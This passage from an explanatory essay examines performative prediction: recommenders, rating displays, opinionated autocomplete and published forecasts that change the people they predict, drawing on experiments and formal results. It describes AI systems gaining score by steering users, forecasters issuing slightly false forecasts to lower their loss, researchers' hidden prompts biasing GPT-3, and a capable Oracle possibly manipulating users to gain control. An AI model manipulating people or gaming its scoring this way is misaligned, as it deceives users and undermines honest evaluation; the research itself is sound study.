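# Value change caused by AI systems that predict people, and when it is illegitimate

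## How a prediction can change the person it is about

Many AI systems predict what people will click, say, choose or approve. People then see the prediction or are affected by what the system does based on it. This can change how they behave and, over time, what they value.

Maria, for example, orders dinner through an app. She eats a burger and fries about half the time and something different on other evenings. Each afternoon the app predicts what she will want and puts that dish at the top of her screen. It usually shows a burger because that is the safest guess, and Maria, tired after work, usually accepts it. A year later, she rarely scrolls down, and when a friend suggests a new restaurant, she would rather have the burger. The app's predictions are now nearly always correct. Nora Ammann's 2023 online essay *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*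 describes a similar case, in which an AI assistant improves its measured performance by narrowing a person's tastes to burgers and fries.

Machine-learning researchers use the term performative prediction for prediction that changes the outcome it is about. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) gives the example of a published estimate of a house's value, which sets expectations that affect the sale price, whereas a forecast of an eclipse has no effect on the moon. A prediction can make itself more or less likely to come true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a platform that displays a video prominently because it predicts a visitor will like it, which makes the visitor more likely to watch. A forecast of light traffic on a road has the opposite effect, because drivers switch to that road and fill it.

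### Behaviour, belief, preference and value

Maria's behaviour, beliefs, preferences and values may each have changed, and they are easy to confuse. Her behaviour is what she does, such as ordering burgers. Her beliefs are what she takes to be true, such as that the burger place delivers on time. Her preferences are what she would choose or rate higher at a given time. Her values are the lasting standards by which she judges what is worth wanting. For example, she might think people should stay curious about unfamiliar food, and still think so after a year of ordering burgers.

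The app records only behaviour. Clicks, orders and minutes of viewing are evidence about preferences, and weaker evidence about values, because the same change in clicks can have several causes. The online post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* makes this point against the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in *Human Compatible* that algorithms built to maximise clicks alter users' preferences so that the users become more predictable. In the post's example, a viewer who discovers a new YouTube channel will probably click on its later videos, so an algorithm may have an incentive to introduce her to it. She has learned that the channel exists, but what she wants, given the same information, may not have changed.

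Asking people directly does not fully solve the problem, because a survey answer can reflect what a person thinks she said earlier. Franklin (2022) cites, in slides on recommendation and preference change, an experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly altered participants' answers about their own preferences. Participants often changed their views to match the false record. To show that a person's values have changed, a researcher would want evidence that she applies the new standard in more than one setting and keeps applying it once she has the full range of options again. Few platforms collect such data. Ammann grants in a footnote to her essay that the changes observed on platforms may not all be changes in values, but adds that they will typically include a non-trivial amount of value change. She offers no measurement to support this.

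### Two ways to lower the error

A predictor here is any system trained or scored on how well it predicts what a person will do, say, choose or approve. Its error can fall because its model of the person has improved or because the person has become easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put this in a short equation. Let φ stand for the model now in use and θ for a new model that might replace it. D(φ) is the pattern of behaviour that people show while φ is in use, and D(θ) is the pattern they would show under θ. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average error of the new model on people as they are now. The average error of the new model after its release, PR(θ), is then:

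PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The equation is a tautology, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say, but it separates two things that a single accuracy figure combines. They use "learning" for a reduction in the first term and "steering" for a reduction in the bracketed term, which represents the model's effect on the people.

Some invented figures for Maria show the difference. Suppose one model finds that she mostly orders burgers on working days, and its predictions are wrong on 2 evenings in 10. It doesn't change her habits, so the bracket is zero and its error after release is 0.2. A cruder model predicts a burger every evening, which is wrong on 5 evenings in 10 given her current habits. But if its constant suggestions lead her to order a burger on 9 evenings in 10, the bracket is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and its error after release is 0.1. The cruder model ends up with the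 lower error, even though it was less accurate about Maria's original habits.

Predictors may not always make people more predictable. Ammann argues in her essay that firms will steer people towards predictable behaviour because it is profitable, and Franklin likewise states in slides that a narrow selection of content makes users more predictable, often without anyone intending it. Micah Carroll, an AI researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, disputed this as a general claim in a comment under Ammann's essay. He pointed out that clickbait may maximise the chance of a click now but leave the user harder to predict later. A system might even score best with users whose tastes keep changing, as long as they stay within a range where almost anything it offers does well. Ammann accepted the correction and answered that the pressure towards predictability comes from performative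 prediction together with the commercial setting in which firms use it.

### How engineers train a recommender

A recommender is software that chooses which videos, posts or products a person sees. In a common design, a model estimates how likely the user is to click on each item, and the system puts the items with the highest estimates at the top. Such a recommender is a predictor in the sense above, and it has unusual influence because its predictions determine what the user has a chance to click on. If the model gives a cookery video a low estimate, the user doesn't see the video and so can't prove the estimate wrong by clicking on it.

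In training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a model so that the model does better on some measure, called the objective. The objective may be accuracy on past clicks, the number of clicks, or hours of viewing. The choice determines which effects on people count towards the score.

A myopic system optimises only the next step, such as the next click. Other systems have a longer horizon, which is the number of future steps over which training sums the reward. Suppose a recommender can show a user either a clickbait video or the first episode of a long series. Users shown the clickbait have a 0.6 chance of clicking on it and a 0.3 chance of clicking on each of the next four recommendations. For the series, these chances are 0.4 and 0.7. A myopic system picks the clickbait because it is more likely to get the next click. With a horizon of five steps, the clickbait is worth 0.6 + 4 × 0.3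 = 1.8 expected clicks and the series 0.4 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.2. The system then picks the series, because showing users the first episode makes them more likely to click on later recommendations.

Engineers often train systems with longer horizons by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the system takes actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards the sequences of actions that brought in more reward. The system needs no theory of human psychology to do this. If some sequence of videos reliably turns occasional viewers into heavy ones, training can find it from the rewards alone. Carroll wrote in his comment that most recommenders of the time were myopic, and that many were already trying multi-step objectives.

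### Accidental, incentivised and operator-directed influence

An accidental influence side effect is a change in people that a system causes but that does not help it meet its training objective. Carroll's example is the narrowing of what people watch on platforms that optimise only for immediate engagement. Popular items get clicks, so the system shows them more and tastes converge, but the convergence itself does not help the system meet its objective. He compares this with the arrival of television, which changed how people produced and consumed information without anyone having optimised for that result. A system can still change people after its incentive to do so is removed. A commenter on the forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* describes a recommender designed to have no incentive to control its users' opinions, and points out that the posts it selects may still influence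 those opinions as a side effect.

An incentivised influence effect is a change in people that raises the system's score, so that training can select for causing it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward, or decreases the loss, that the system receives during training. One of the paper's examples is a recommender that draws users into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already put in. The paper also mentions addiction, which a recommender cannot cause in a single step but might cause over many. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may still fail to learn an incentivised behaviour because it had too little data or training, or because training settled on some other solution.

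Operator-directed influence is a change in people that a human operator instructs the system to cause. A forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) described people who push vaccination and will accept any forecast of widespread disease, however ill-founded, as a means of persuasion. If a health agency told an AI system to produce such forecasts, the resulting change in the public would be operator-directed. Responsibility is easier to trace here because someone gave an order.

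Whether influence is accidental or incentivised depends partly on what one counts as the system, a point Ammann raised in her answer to Carroll. Consider a firm that runs two versions of a myopic recommender for a month and keeps the version whose users came back more often. Neither version is rewarded for changing its users' habits, but the firm's procedure selects for the version that changes them. The influence is accidental if the system is only the software, but incentivised if the system includes the firm. An analysis therefore has to specify what is doing the optimising before it can apply either label.

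### Where the question comes from

Social scientists worried about forecasts that change what they predict long before recommender systems existed. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, showed that a published forecast can still come true. If the vote depends on the forecast, and a small change in the forecast never makes the vote jump, then at least one forecast equals the vote it produces. Such a forecast may not be very useful. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives simple examples in which predictions agree with the outcomes they cause but explain none of the variation among those outcomes.

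Simon had two effects in mind. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, define the bandwagon effect as a shift of votes towards leading parties and the underdog effect as a shift towards trailing ones, and report that published studies differ on the strength of both. A survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* found a bandwagon effect and no underdog effect. Forecasts can also keep voters at home. Another forecaster in the interviews for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* recalled the British election of 1970, when, as he told it, Labour supporters expected a landslide and did not bother to vote, and Labour lost. This is one person's recollection and cannot establish why Labour lost. It does show how a forecast could change people's behaviour without changing their values, since a supporter who stayed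 at home may have changed only her belief about the result.

This older work was about whether a public forecast could be right. In a 2023 series of essays, Ammann took up the separate question of whether people are wronged when a forecast influences them. Her case, as outlined in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, rests on three premises. The first is that human values are malleable. The second is that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, which for Ammann depends on how the change came about (roughly, whether the person could direct and correct it) and not on which values result. The third is that AI systems can affect how values change, increasingly so as they become more capable. In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) supports the first premise by pointing out that people meet situations they have never considered, and can only form a view of what matters in them by extending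 or revising their values. She concludes, in the words of her workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, that AI systems should "neither cause value change illegitimately, nor forestall legitimate cases of value change". The second half of that demand concerns lock-in, where a system learns a person's preferences and then holds the person to them.

Carroll's comment on the fourth essay introduced the distinction between accidental and incentivised influence. In her essay, Ammann had attributed the danger largely to firms' power to steer their users for profit. Carroll thought this was misleading. He argued that a wholly benevolent firm would face the same problem, because nobody knows how to specify which changes in a person are legitimate. If such a firm trained a system over many steps, the system could still learn to change people in whatever way its flawed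 objective rewarded.

Two questions therefore arise about any system that predicts people and changes them. Does the change improve the system's score on its training objective? And by which standard, if any, is the change illegitimate? An answer to one does not settle the other. If a language-learning app scores higher when its users come to love Italian, most of those users would still welcome the change. Maria may have good reason to object to the loss of her curiosity even if that loss did not raise the app's score.

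## Predicted ratings and suggested words shown to the user

A film website shows a predicted rating of four stars beside the box where a visitor enters her own. An email program shows suggestions for the next few words of a message in grey, and the writer can press a key to accept them. In both cases, the person sees the prediction just before she rates or writes. Researchers have run controlled experiments on both, some using false or one-sided predictions.

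### Ratings that move towards the displayed number

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to rate films they had already rated once. When the screen showed no prediction, people mostly repeated their earlier rating. When it showed one, their new rating moved towards it, whether or not the prediction was accurate. A good prediction will often match an honest rating anyway, so the researchers could tell influence from agreement only by showing wrong predictions to people whose earlier ratings they knew. Participants could, however, detect a system that manipulated its predictions.

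*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments, two of them with television programmes, in which viewers' ratings moved towards the system's prediction. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to keep a judgement close to a number one has just seen. The viewers gave their ratings immediately after watching, so they had less need to treat the prediction as a hint than someone who has to reconstruct her opinion of a film she saw years ago. The size of the effect also depended on how reliable the viewers believed the system to be, which it should not have done if any number would have influenced them equally.

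The effect was linear over the range of distortions that the researchers tried, so doubling the distortion doubled the shift, and even small distortions had some effect. A simple way to write this is:

y = t + b(p − t)

Here t is the rating a viewer would give if she saw no prediction, p is the prediction on the screen, y is the rating she enters, and b is the share of the gap between t and p that she closes. If b is 0.3 (an invented value) and she would rate a programme 3 stars without a prediction, she enters 3.3 when shown a prediction of 4, 3.6 when shown 5, and 2.7 when shown 2.

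It's less clear what the extra 0.3 of a star represents. She may have enjoyed the programme more because she expected to, or enjoyed it as much as she would have anyway and become unsure whether to call that "a three" or "a four". Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, tested different ways of displaying the prediction and found that graphical displays biased ratings less than numerical ones, although no display removed the bias completely. Part of the cause was scale compatibility, meaning that a number affects an answer more when both use the same scale. That part looks like a change in the viewer's answer rather than her opinion, because it arises when she turns her impression into a number. But they found that scale compatibility was not the only cause, so some of the shift could be a changed opinion of the programme.

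None of this is a change in values. A viewer who rates a detective series slightly higher has not adopted a new standard for judging television. The experiments also collected ratings right after viewing, so we can't tell from them whether she would choose a similar series the following week.

### When shifted ratings become training data

Recommenders learn from users' ratings, so a shifted rating can affect what the system shows other users. Cosley and colleagues warned that opinions influenced by recommendations might be less useful for generating recommendations for others.

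In the invented example above, the system predicted 4 stars for a programme that the viewer would have rated at 3, an error of one star. She entered 3.3, so the recorded error is only 0.7. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the 0.3 reduction is steering, because the system did not predict her taste any better. A company that measures accuracy on ratings that people entered after seeing the prediction will therefore overestimate its system's accuracy. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* lists performance metrics among the things that its findings call into question.

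Suppose the system learns from the 3.3 and displays it to a second viewer with the same taste. She enters 3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 3.09, and after a few more rounds the distortion has almost disappeared. The distortion lasts if something renews it. For example, if a shop adds one star to every prediction before displaying it, the ratings settle at about 3.43, because each new prediction starts from ratings that the last one had already raised. The lasting shift is bc/(1 − b), where c is the amount added each time. When b is 0.3, the loop raises the shift only from 0.3 stars in the first round to about 0.43, but when b is 0.6, it raises the shift from 0.6 to 1.5 stars. This assumes that every rating comes from someone who saw the prediction. Ratings from people who didn't see it would pull the average back towards 3.

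Anchoring lowers the recorded error, but training still doesn't favor false ratings. Under the equation above, the recorded error is always (1 − b) times the real one, so the true rating, p = t, is still the prediction with the lowest recorded error. The influence on the viewer is an accidental side effect. This may no longer hold if the system includes the company's designers. A stronger pull makes every prediction look more accurate, so a company that chose between display designs by recorded accuracy could end up choosing a numerical display over a graphical one because the numerical one biases people more.

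People also defer to predictions on questions that have a correct answer. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants completed 300 trials in which they judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They then saw a biased AI system's answer and could change their own. They did so on about 33% of the trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs, and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. They were changing a belief about the faces, and they had some reason to defer, because the researchers had told them that the algorithm "was trained to perform the task". The paper also reports that working with the biased AI increased the participants' own bias.

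Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine the same loop in a hospital. Physicians confirm the diagnoses that an AI system suggests, the system learns from the confirmations, and the range of diagnoses narrows. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why the loop could matter more in medicine than on a film website, where an inflated rating wastes someone's evening. Physicians who mostly confirm suggestions may lose the skill they need to notice a wrong one.

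### Writing assistants that favour one side

A writing assistant that completes sentences runs on a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting likely next words. The sentences it suggests can contain arguments, unlike a rating, which is a single number.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, recruited 1,506 people in the United States to write a reply of at least five sentences in a mock online discussion about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. Another 508 used a writing assistant set up to favor the view that social media is good, and 491 used one set up to favor the view that it is bad. The assistant ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The researchers inserted hidden instructions before and within each participant's text to steer the model toward the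 assigned side. About a second and a half after participants stopped typing, a suggestion appeared, which they could accept one word at a time.

Independent judges labelled each sentence in the posts. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an effect of the same size in the other direction. Some of the effect came from convenience, because people who finished quickly followed the assistant more closely. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and those who spent four to six minutes on the task still differed from the control group.

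A post can express a view that its writer doesn't hold, so Jakesch and colleagues also surveyed participants about their opinions afterwards. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effects on stated opinion in the two directions were 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which are small by the usual conventions and less than half the effect on the writing.

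Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions beforehand, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. They asked afterwards what participants had thought before taking part, and these recollections also differed between the groups, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some participants may have come to believe that they had always held the view the assistant had helped them write. Demand effects, where participants give the answer they think the researchers want, could also explain the survey results. Jakesch and colleagues consider this unlikely, because only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

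### Warnings, and suggestions that writers reject

Several of the same researchers published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those whose AI assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than the control group. Another group had no assistant but read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. The list had a weaker effect, so the information in the arguments can't account for the whole shift.

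In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, so the results did not depend on participants remembering their earlier views. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group did not move. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and explained it to others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University who worked on the study, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

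In the experiment on testing, about 30% of the assisted writers accepted none of the suggested text. Even their views moved by almost half a point, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This is weaker evidence than the overall result, because the researchers assigned the assistant at random but the writers decided whether to accept its suggestions. People who reject every suggestion may differ from the average member of the control group in other ways.

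*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) gives a plausible account of how a rejected suggestion could still have an effect. The researchers had 19 people write with an opinionated assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session on screen. Participants often began to judge the assistant's suggestion before they had worked out what they wanted to say. They then built on its idea or argued with it, instead of searching their own memory for one. In the records of 1,291 writing sessions, people who had seen suggestions on a topic were much more likely to cover it in their essays, even after the researchers accounted for text copied from the assistant. This may be partly because the model continues what the writer has typed, and so tends to suggest topics the writer was already approaching.

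The writers in the interviews felt fully in control because they could edit anything. In the 2026 experiments, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. These findings are a problem for a standard like Ammann's, which depends on whether the person could direct and correct the change. The writers could correct the text, but most saw no reason to check whether their opinions had changed with it. Since the warnings failed, an on-screen notice would probably not be enough to meet such a standard.

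A change in a person's opinion does not by itself show that her values changed. Her view of the death penalty may well rest on her values, such as whether she thinks punishment should be retribution, but it may also rest on facts and arguments. One suggestion in the study was that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans cruel and unusual punishment. A participant who finds this convincing may change her opinion of the policy while judging it by the same standard as before. If her values had changed, her answers to questions the assistant made no suggestions about, such as life sentences for teenagers, should differ too, even months later.

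Neither the 2023 study nor the 2026 one followed people for that long. Jakesch and colleagues call the shift in their experiment "likely transient", and Dolan reports that the later experiments measured only short-term effects. It is also unknown whether repeated use adds to the effect. There is some evidence that conversations with chatbots instructed to persuade cause longer-lasting change. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) still found shifted moral judgements after two weeks among the 47 participants who returned. But a chatbot arguing for a position is a different kind of influence from a few grey words suggested after the cursor.

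### Whether suggestions make people more alike

Millions of people can receive suggestions from the same model, so one worry is that they will come to write and think alike. The evidence about wording is fairly consistent. Bhat and colleagues cite experiments in which people who wrote with suggestions used shorter sentences, more predictable language and more standard phrases. *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) reports one of these experiments. Suggestion models also tend to offer positive wording, and people who use them write more positively. A word predictor can therefore become more accurate because the writer accepts its safest guess, as happens with the app that predicts Maria's dinner.

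An assistant can shift writers' opinions without making them more alike. Suppose one writer starts at 2 on a five-point scale and another at 4, and the assistant favours 5. If both move up by half a point, the average rises but they are still two points apart. They become more alike only if the one who started further from the assistant's position moves more. Jakesch and colleagues found that participants who probably disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, which would tend to work against convergence. Naaman told Science News that AI can homogenise people's thoughts as well as their words, but the experiments he was describing measured how far opinions moved, not whether they became more alike.

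A shared shift can still have large consequences. Naaman's example is an American election decided by 20,000 voters in Pennsylvania. People have always picked up opinions from friends, newspapers and colleagues, but these sources push in different directions and partly cancel out, while one widely used model pushes everyone the same way. Small audits cited by Jakesch and colleagues found that the values in GPT-3's output were closer to dominant American values than to those of other cultures, so the direction of the push is not random.

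Text written with an assistant may later become training data, as ratings do. Jakesch and colleagues point out that when people's writing takes on the views a model tends to suggest, those views become more common in the text used to train future models, which may then suggest them more often. Nobody in these experiments trained a second model on the participants' essays, so the size of this effect is unknown. The arithmetic of the star ratings suggests that it would depend heavily on how often people write without an assistant.

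### Who chose the bias and what the model gained

The influence in the writing experiments counts as accidental, even though the researchers chose the bias on purpose, because the label depends on whether influencing people helped the model meet its training objective. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next words of existing text, and its training ended before the experiment began. Jakesch and colleagues changed its output by adding instructions, without changing its parameters, and the participants' survey answers did not feed back into it. Training therefore could not have selected for the influence.

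The influence was close to operator-directed, since the researchers told the model to argue for one side to find out whether users' opinions would shift toward it. Jakesch and colleagues warn that political and commercial groups could use the same simple method to promote views of their choice. An ordinary assistant may also favor one side because of the text it learned from, without anyone having chosen that. A user could have the same complaint about her changed opinion in all of these situations, but only in some of them did someone tell the model to favor a side.

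A modest change in training would give the model an incentive to make users easier to predict. Suppose a company rewarded its assistant for the total number of suggestions a user accepted over a year. A user who had picked up phrases the assistant often suggested, and perhaps its opinions, would accept more suggestions in December than she had in January. Training could then favour the early suggestions that had made her easier to predict.

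## A forecaster scored for accuracy whose forecasts are published

Suppose a secondary school wants to predict how many of its music pupils will go on with music next year. If the school publishes no forecast, 30% will. If it does publish one, pupils read it as a sign of what their friends will do, and the share q who go on depends on the forecast p:

q = 0.2 + 0.5p

In this invented case, a forecast of 60% would lead 50% of pupils to go on, and a forecast of 10% would lead 25% to do so.

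The school scores its forecasting program by average squared error, or Brier score, where lower is better. Each pupil adds a loss of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability that she goes on, and y is 1 if she goes on and 0 if she stops. When the forecast is 0.4, a pupil who goes on adds 0.36 and a pupil who stops adds 0.16.

### Two programs that each move the share by ten points

One way to run the program is to refit it to each year's data. After the year without a forecast, it publishes 30%, and 35% of pupils go on. It then publishes 35%, and 37.5% go on. The gap between the forecast and 40% halves every year. A forecast of 40% comes true, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and its expected loss is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24.

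A different program takes its own effect into account. It works out the loss that each possible forecast would have after publication:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.2 + 0.1p

The expected loss is lowest, at 0.20, when p is 0. The program then forecasts that no pupils will go on with music, but 20% do. This false forecast scores better than a forecast of 40%, which would be true.

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, use a standard way of splitting the loss that explains why:

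expected loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the forecast's error. The second is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the exact share, because she still can't tell which pupils will go on. This uncertainty is largest when the share is 50% and zero when all pupils do the same thing.

| Published forecast | Share who go on | Error | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
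| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Both programs move the share ten points away from the 30% who would have gone on without a forecast. For the refitted program, this influence made the score worse, since the loss would have been 0.21 had the school kept its first forecast of 30% secret. Refitting also takes last year's data as given and doesn't compare what pupils would do under different forecasts, so its influence is an accidental side effect. The other program picks 0% because of what the announcement does to the pupils, so its influence is incentivised. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the improvement comes entirely from steering, because a forecast of 0% would have a loss of 0.40 if pupils behaved as they do under the 40% forecast.

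The same forecast could also be published by accident. If a clerk left a box empty and the school's website displayed it as 0%, the share would fall to 20% and the loss would be 0.20, but nobody would have selected the forecast for its effect.

A pupil who gives up the orchestra because she expects to be alone there may still care about music as much as before. She has a clear complaint against the 0% forecast, which was false. The 40% forecast is harder to object to, although it is true only because the school published it.

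A very small difference between two schools can reverse the direction of the push. If both have a slope of 0.5, but refitting would settle at 49% in one and 51% in the other, the program that takes its effect into account would announce 0% in the first and 100% in the second. The shares would then become 24.5% and 75.5%.

### Performative stability and performative optimality

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that introduced the term, gave names to the two kinds of forecast. The 40% forecast is performatively stable and the 0% forecast is performatively optimal. In the notation used for Maria's dinner app, where Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the error of model θ on people as they are under model φ:

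- θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower error on the people as they are under θ, so that Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every θ′.
- θ is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error after its own release, so that Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every θ′.

The definitions of stability and optimality differ only in the last term. A test for stability compares models while holding people's behaviour fixed, whereas a test for optimality lets their behaviour change with each model.

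Perdomo and colleagues also proved that repeated refitting converges to a stable model if ε < γ/β. ε measures how strongly people react to the model. A change of size d in the model changes the distribution of outcomes by at most εd. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how fast the function's slope can change as the model or the data change. For squared error, γ and β both equal 2, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. At the music school ε is 0.5, which is why the distance to 40% halves every year.

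Refitting can fail when people react more sharply. In one of the paper's examples, every outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half, and 1 if it is lower. The refitted forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable forecast exists. The performatively optimal forecast is one half, which never matches the outcome.

The paper also guarantees that stable and optimal models lie close together when influence is weak. At the music school this doesn't help, because the guaranteed maximum distance is 1, the whole range from 0% to 100%. If the slope were 0.2 and refitting still settled at 40%, the optimal forecast would be 36.7% and the resulting share 39.3%, which few people would notice was different from 40%. With a slope of 0.4, the forecast would be 20% and the share 32%. Above a slope of about 0.44, the optimal forecast would be 0%. The danger therefore grows with the forecaster's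 performative power, its ability to change people by changing its algorithm.

### What scoring rules can do when forecasts have effects

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score and the logarithmic score, which engineers use to train language models, are both strictly proper. These guarantees assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces this assumption to an explicit statement by McCarthy in 1956.

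Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examined what happens without it. They count a report as honest if it matches what the expert believes after making it, as the 40% forecast does. They proved that for every strictly proper rule there are situations in which the only honest report doesn't get the best score, even when people react only weakly. They also proved that if the reaction is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class, the probability is zero that an honest report strictly between the extremes is also the best-scoring one.

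The music school example shows why. If the program announces 38% instead of 40%, the share falls to 39%, and the error part of the loss rises from 0 to 0.0001. The uncertainty part falls from 0.24 to 0.2379, a drop 21 times as large as that rise. A small lie adds almost nothing to the error part because a proper score is flat near the truth, but the change in people's behaviour is proportional to the lie. The program therefore gains from a small lie except by coincidence, such as when the share is exactly 50%.

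The size of the lie depends on the scoring rule and on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. For the Brier score with two outcomes, a bound from Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the forecast's error is at most the slope times the forecast's distance from 50%. At the music school, this allows an error of 25 percentage points, and the actual error is 20. In their simulation of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. These were simple linear cases, so we can't infer from them how large real forecasters' errors would be.

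For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence can choose a proper scoring rule that makes the best report as close to honest as she likes. The stakes must then vary enormously, so that the expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. A model trained on such a rule might predict badly wherever the stakes are low. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper rule achieves this for three outcomes, and that when the influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation on yes-or-no questions, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model where the user can carry out audits.

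Boeken and colleagues propose scoring an estimate of the distance between the forecast and the outcomes it led to, leaving out the uncertainty in the outcomes themselves. The music school could pick two pupils at random and multiply their two errors, (p − y₁)(p − y₂). If the pupils decide independently given the forecast, the average of this product is (p − q)², which is 0 for the 40% forecast and 0.04 for the 0% forecast, so the forecaster gains nothing by lying. But the estimate needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, so it can't be used for a presidential election, which produces only one.

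Another option is to train for stability, as refitting does. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend methods of this kind because they lead to honest forecasts without rewarding the choice of one honest forecast over another. In their example, a newspaper predicts the risk of a bank run and readers react to the forecast. Given the formula for that reaction, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each match the risk they cause. If the newspaper starts at 55% and keeps updating to the risk that its last forecast caused, it ends at 10%. If it starts at 65%, it ends at 90%. Both final forecasts are honest and have a Brier loss of 0.09. The starting forecast therefore determines, by accident, whether the bank will probably survive.

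### The side effects of optimising

Perdomo and colleagues treat performative risk, the loss after release, as a natural objective for a designer to minimise. Tsoy and colleagues asked how minimising it affects forecasts and people, compared with publishing the last share observed. They measured bias, the gap between the forecast and the resulting share, and shift, the gap between that share and what it would have been without any influence.

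When people move towards the forecast and the share starts at its natural level, optimising causes both bias and shift, while refitting causes neither. This result assumes that publishing the natural share leaves it unchanged. At the music school, even refitting causes a shift, because any forecast above 20% encourages pupils. When people move away from the forecast, as drivers do when they hear that a road is clear, optimising shifts them less than refitting does, so taking one's own effect into account is not always the more intrusive policy.

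One of their cases is a company that estimates how many patients its drug cures. Patients who expect the drug to work do better, so an exaggerated estimate lowers the company's prediction loss and cures more people. The patients may be glad of this, but doctors who compare published estimates will find it harder to identify the best drug.

Whether the company distorts its forecast also depends on how many rounds it plans for. If the forecast is tested before people have had time to react to it, a company that minimises its loss over one round publishes the true share. If it minimises its loss over two rounds, it distorts the first forecast, accepting a loss now so that people are easier to predict in the second round. In a simulation with many rounds, the algorithm wasn't given the size of its effect, so it published extreme forecasts at random for the first four rounds to measure how people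 reacted. It soon settled near the biased forecasts that the theory predicts. These results assume that outcomes are yes-or-no and that people react linearly to the forecast.

A forecaster can end up exploiting its influence without anyone programming it to. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways this can happen, including a model searching for the forecast with the best expected score, and competition between firms favouring the models that score best in use. The incentive can stay hidden until a change in the training procedure reveals it.

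### Scoring only forecasts that nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from the fact that an unread forecast can't influence anyone. They worried that a very capable Oracle (in their sense, an AI system that can only answer questions) might manipulate its users through its answers, perhaps to gain more control over the world.

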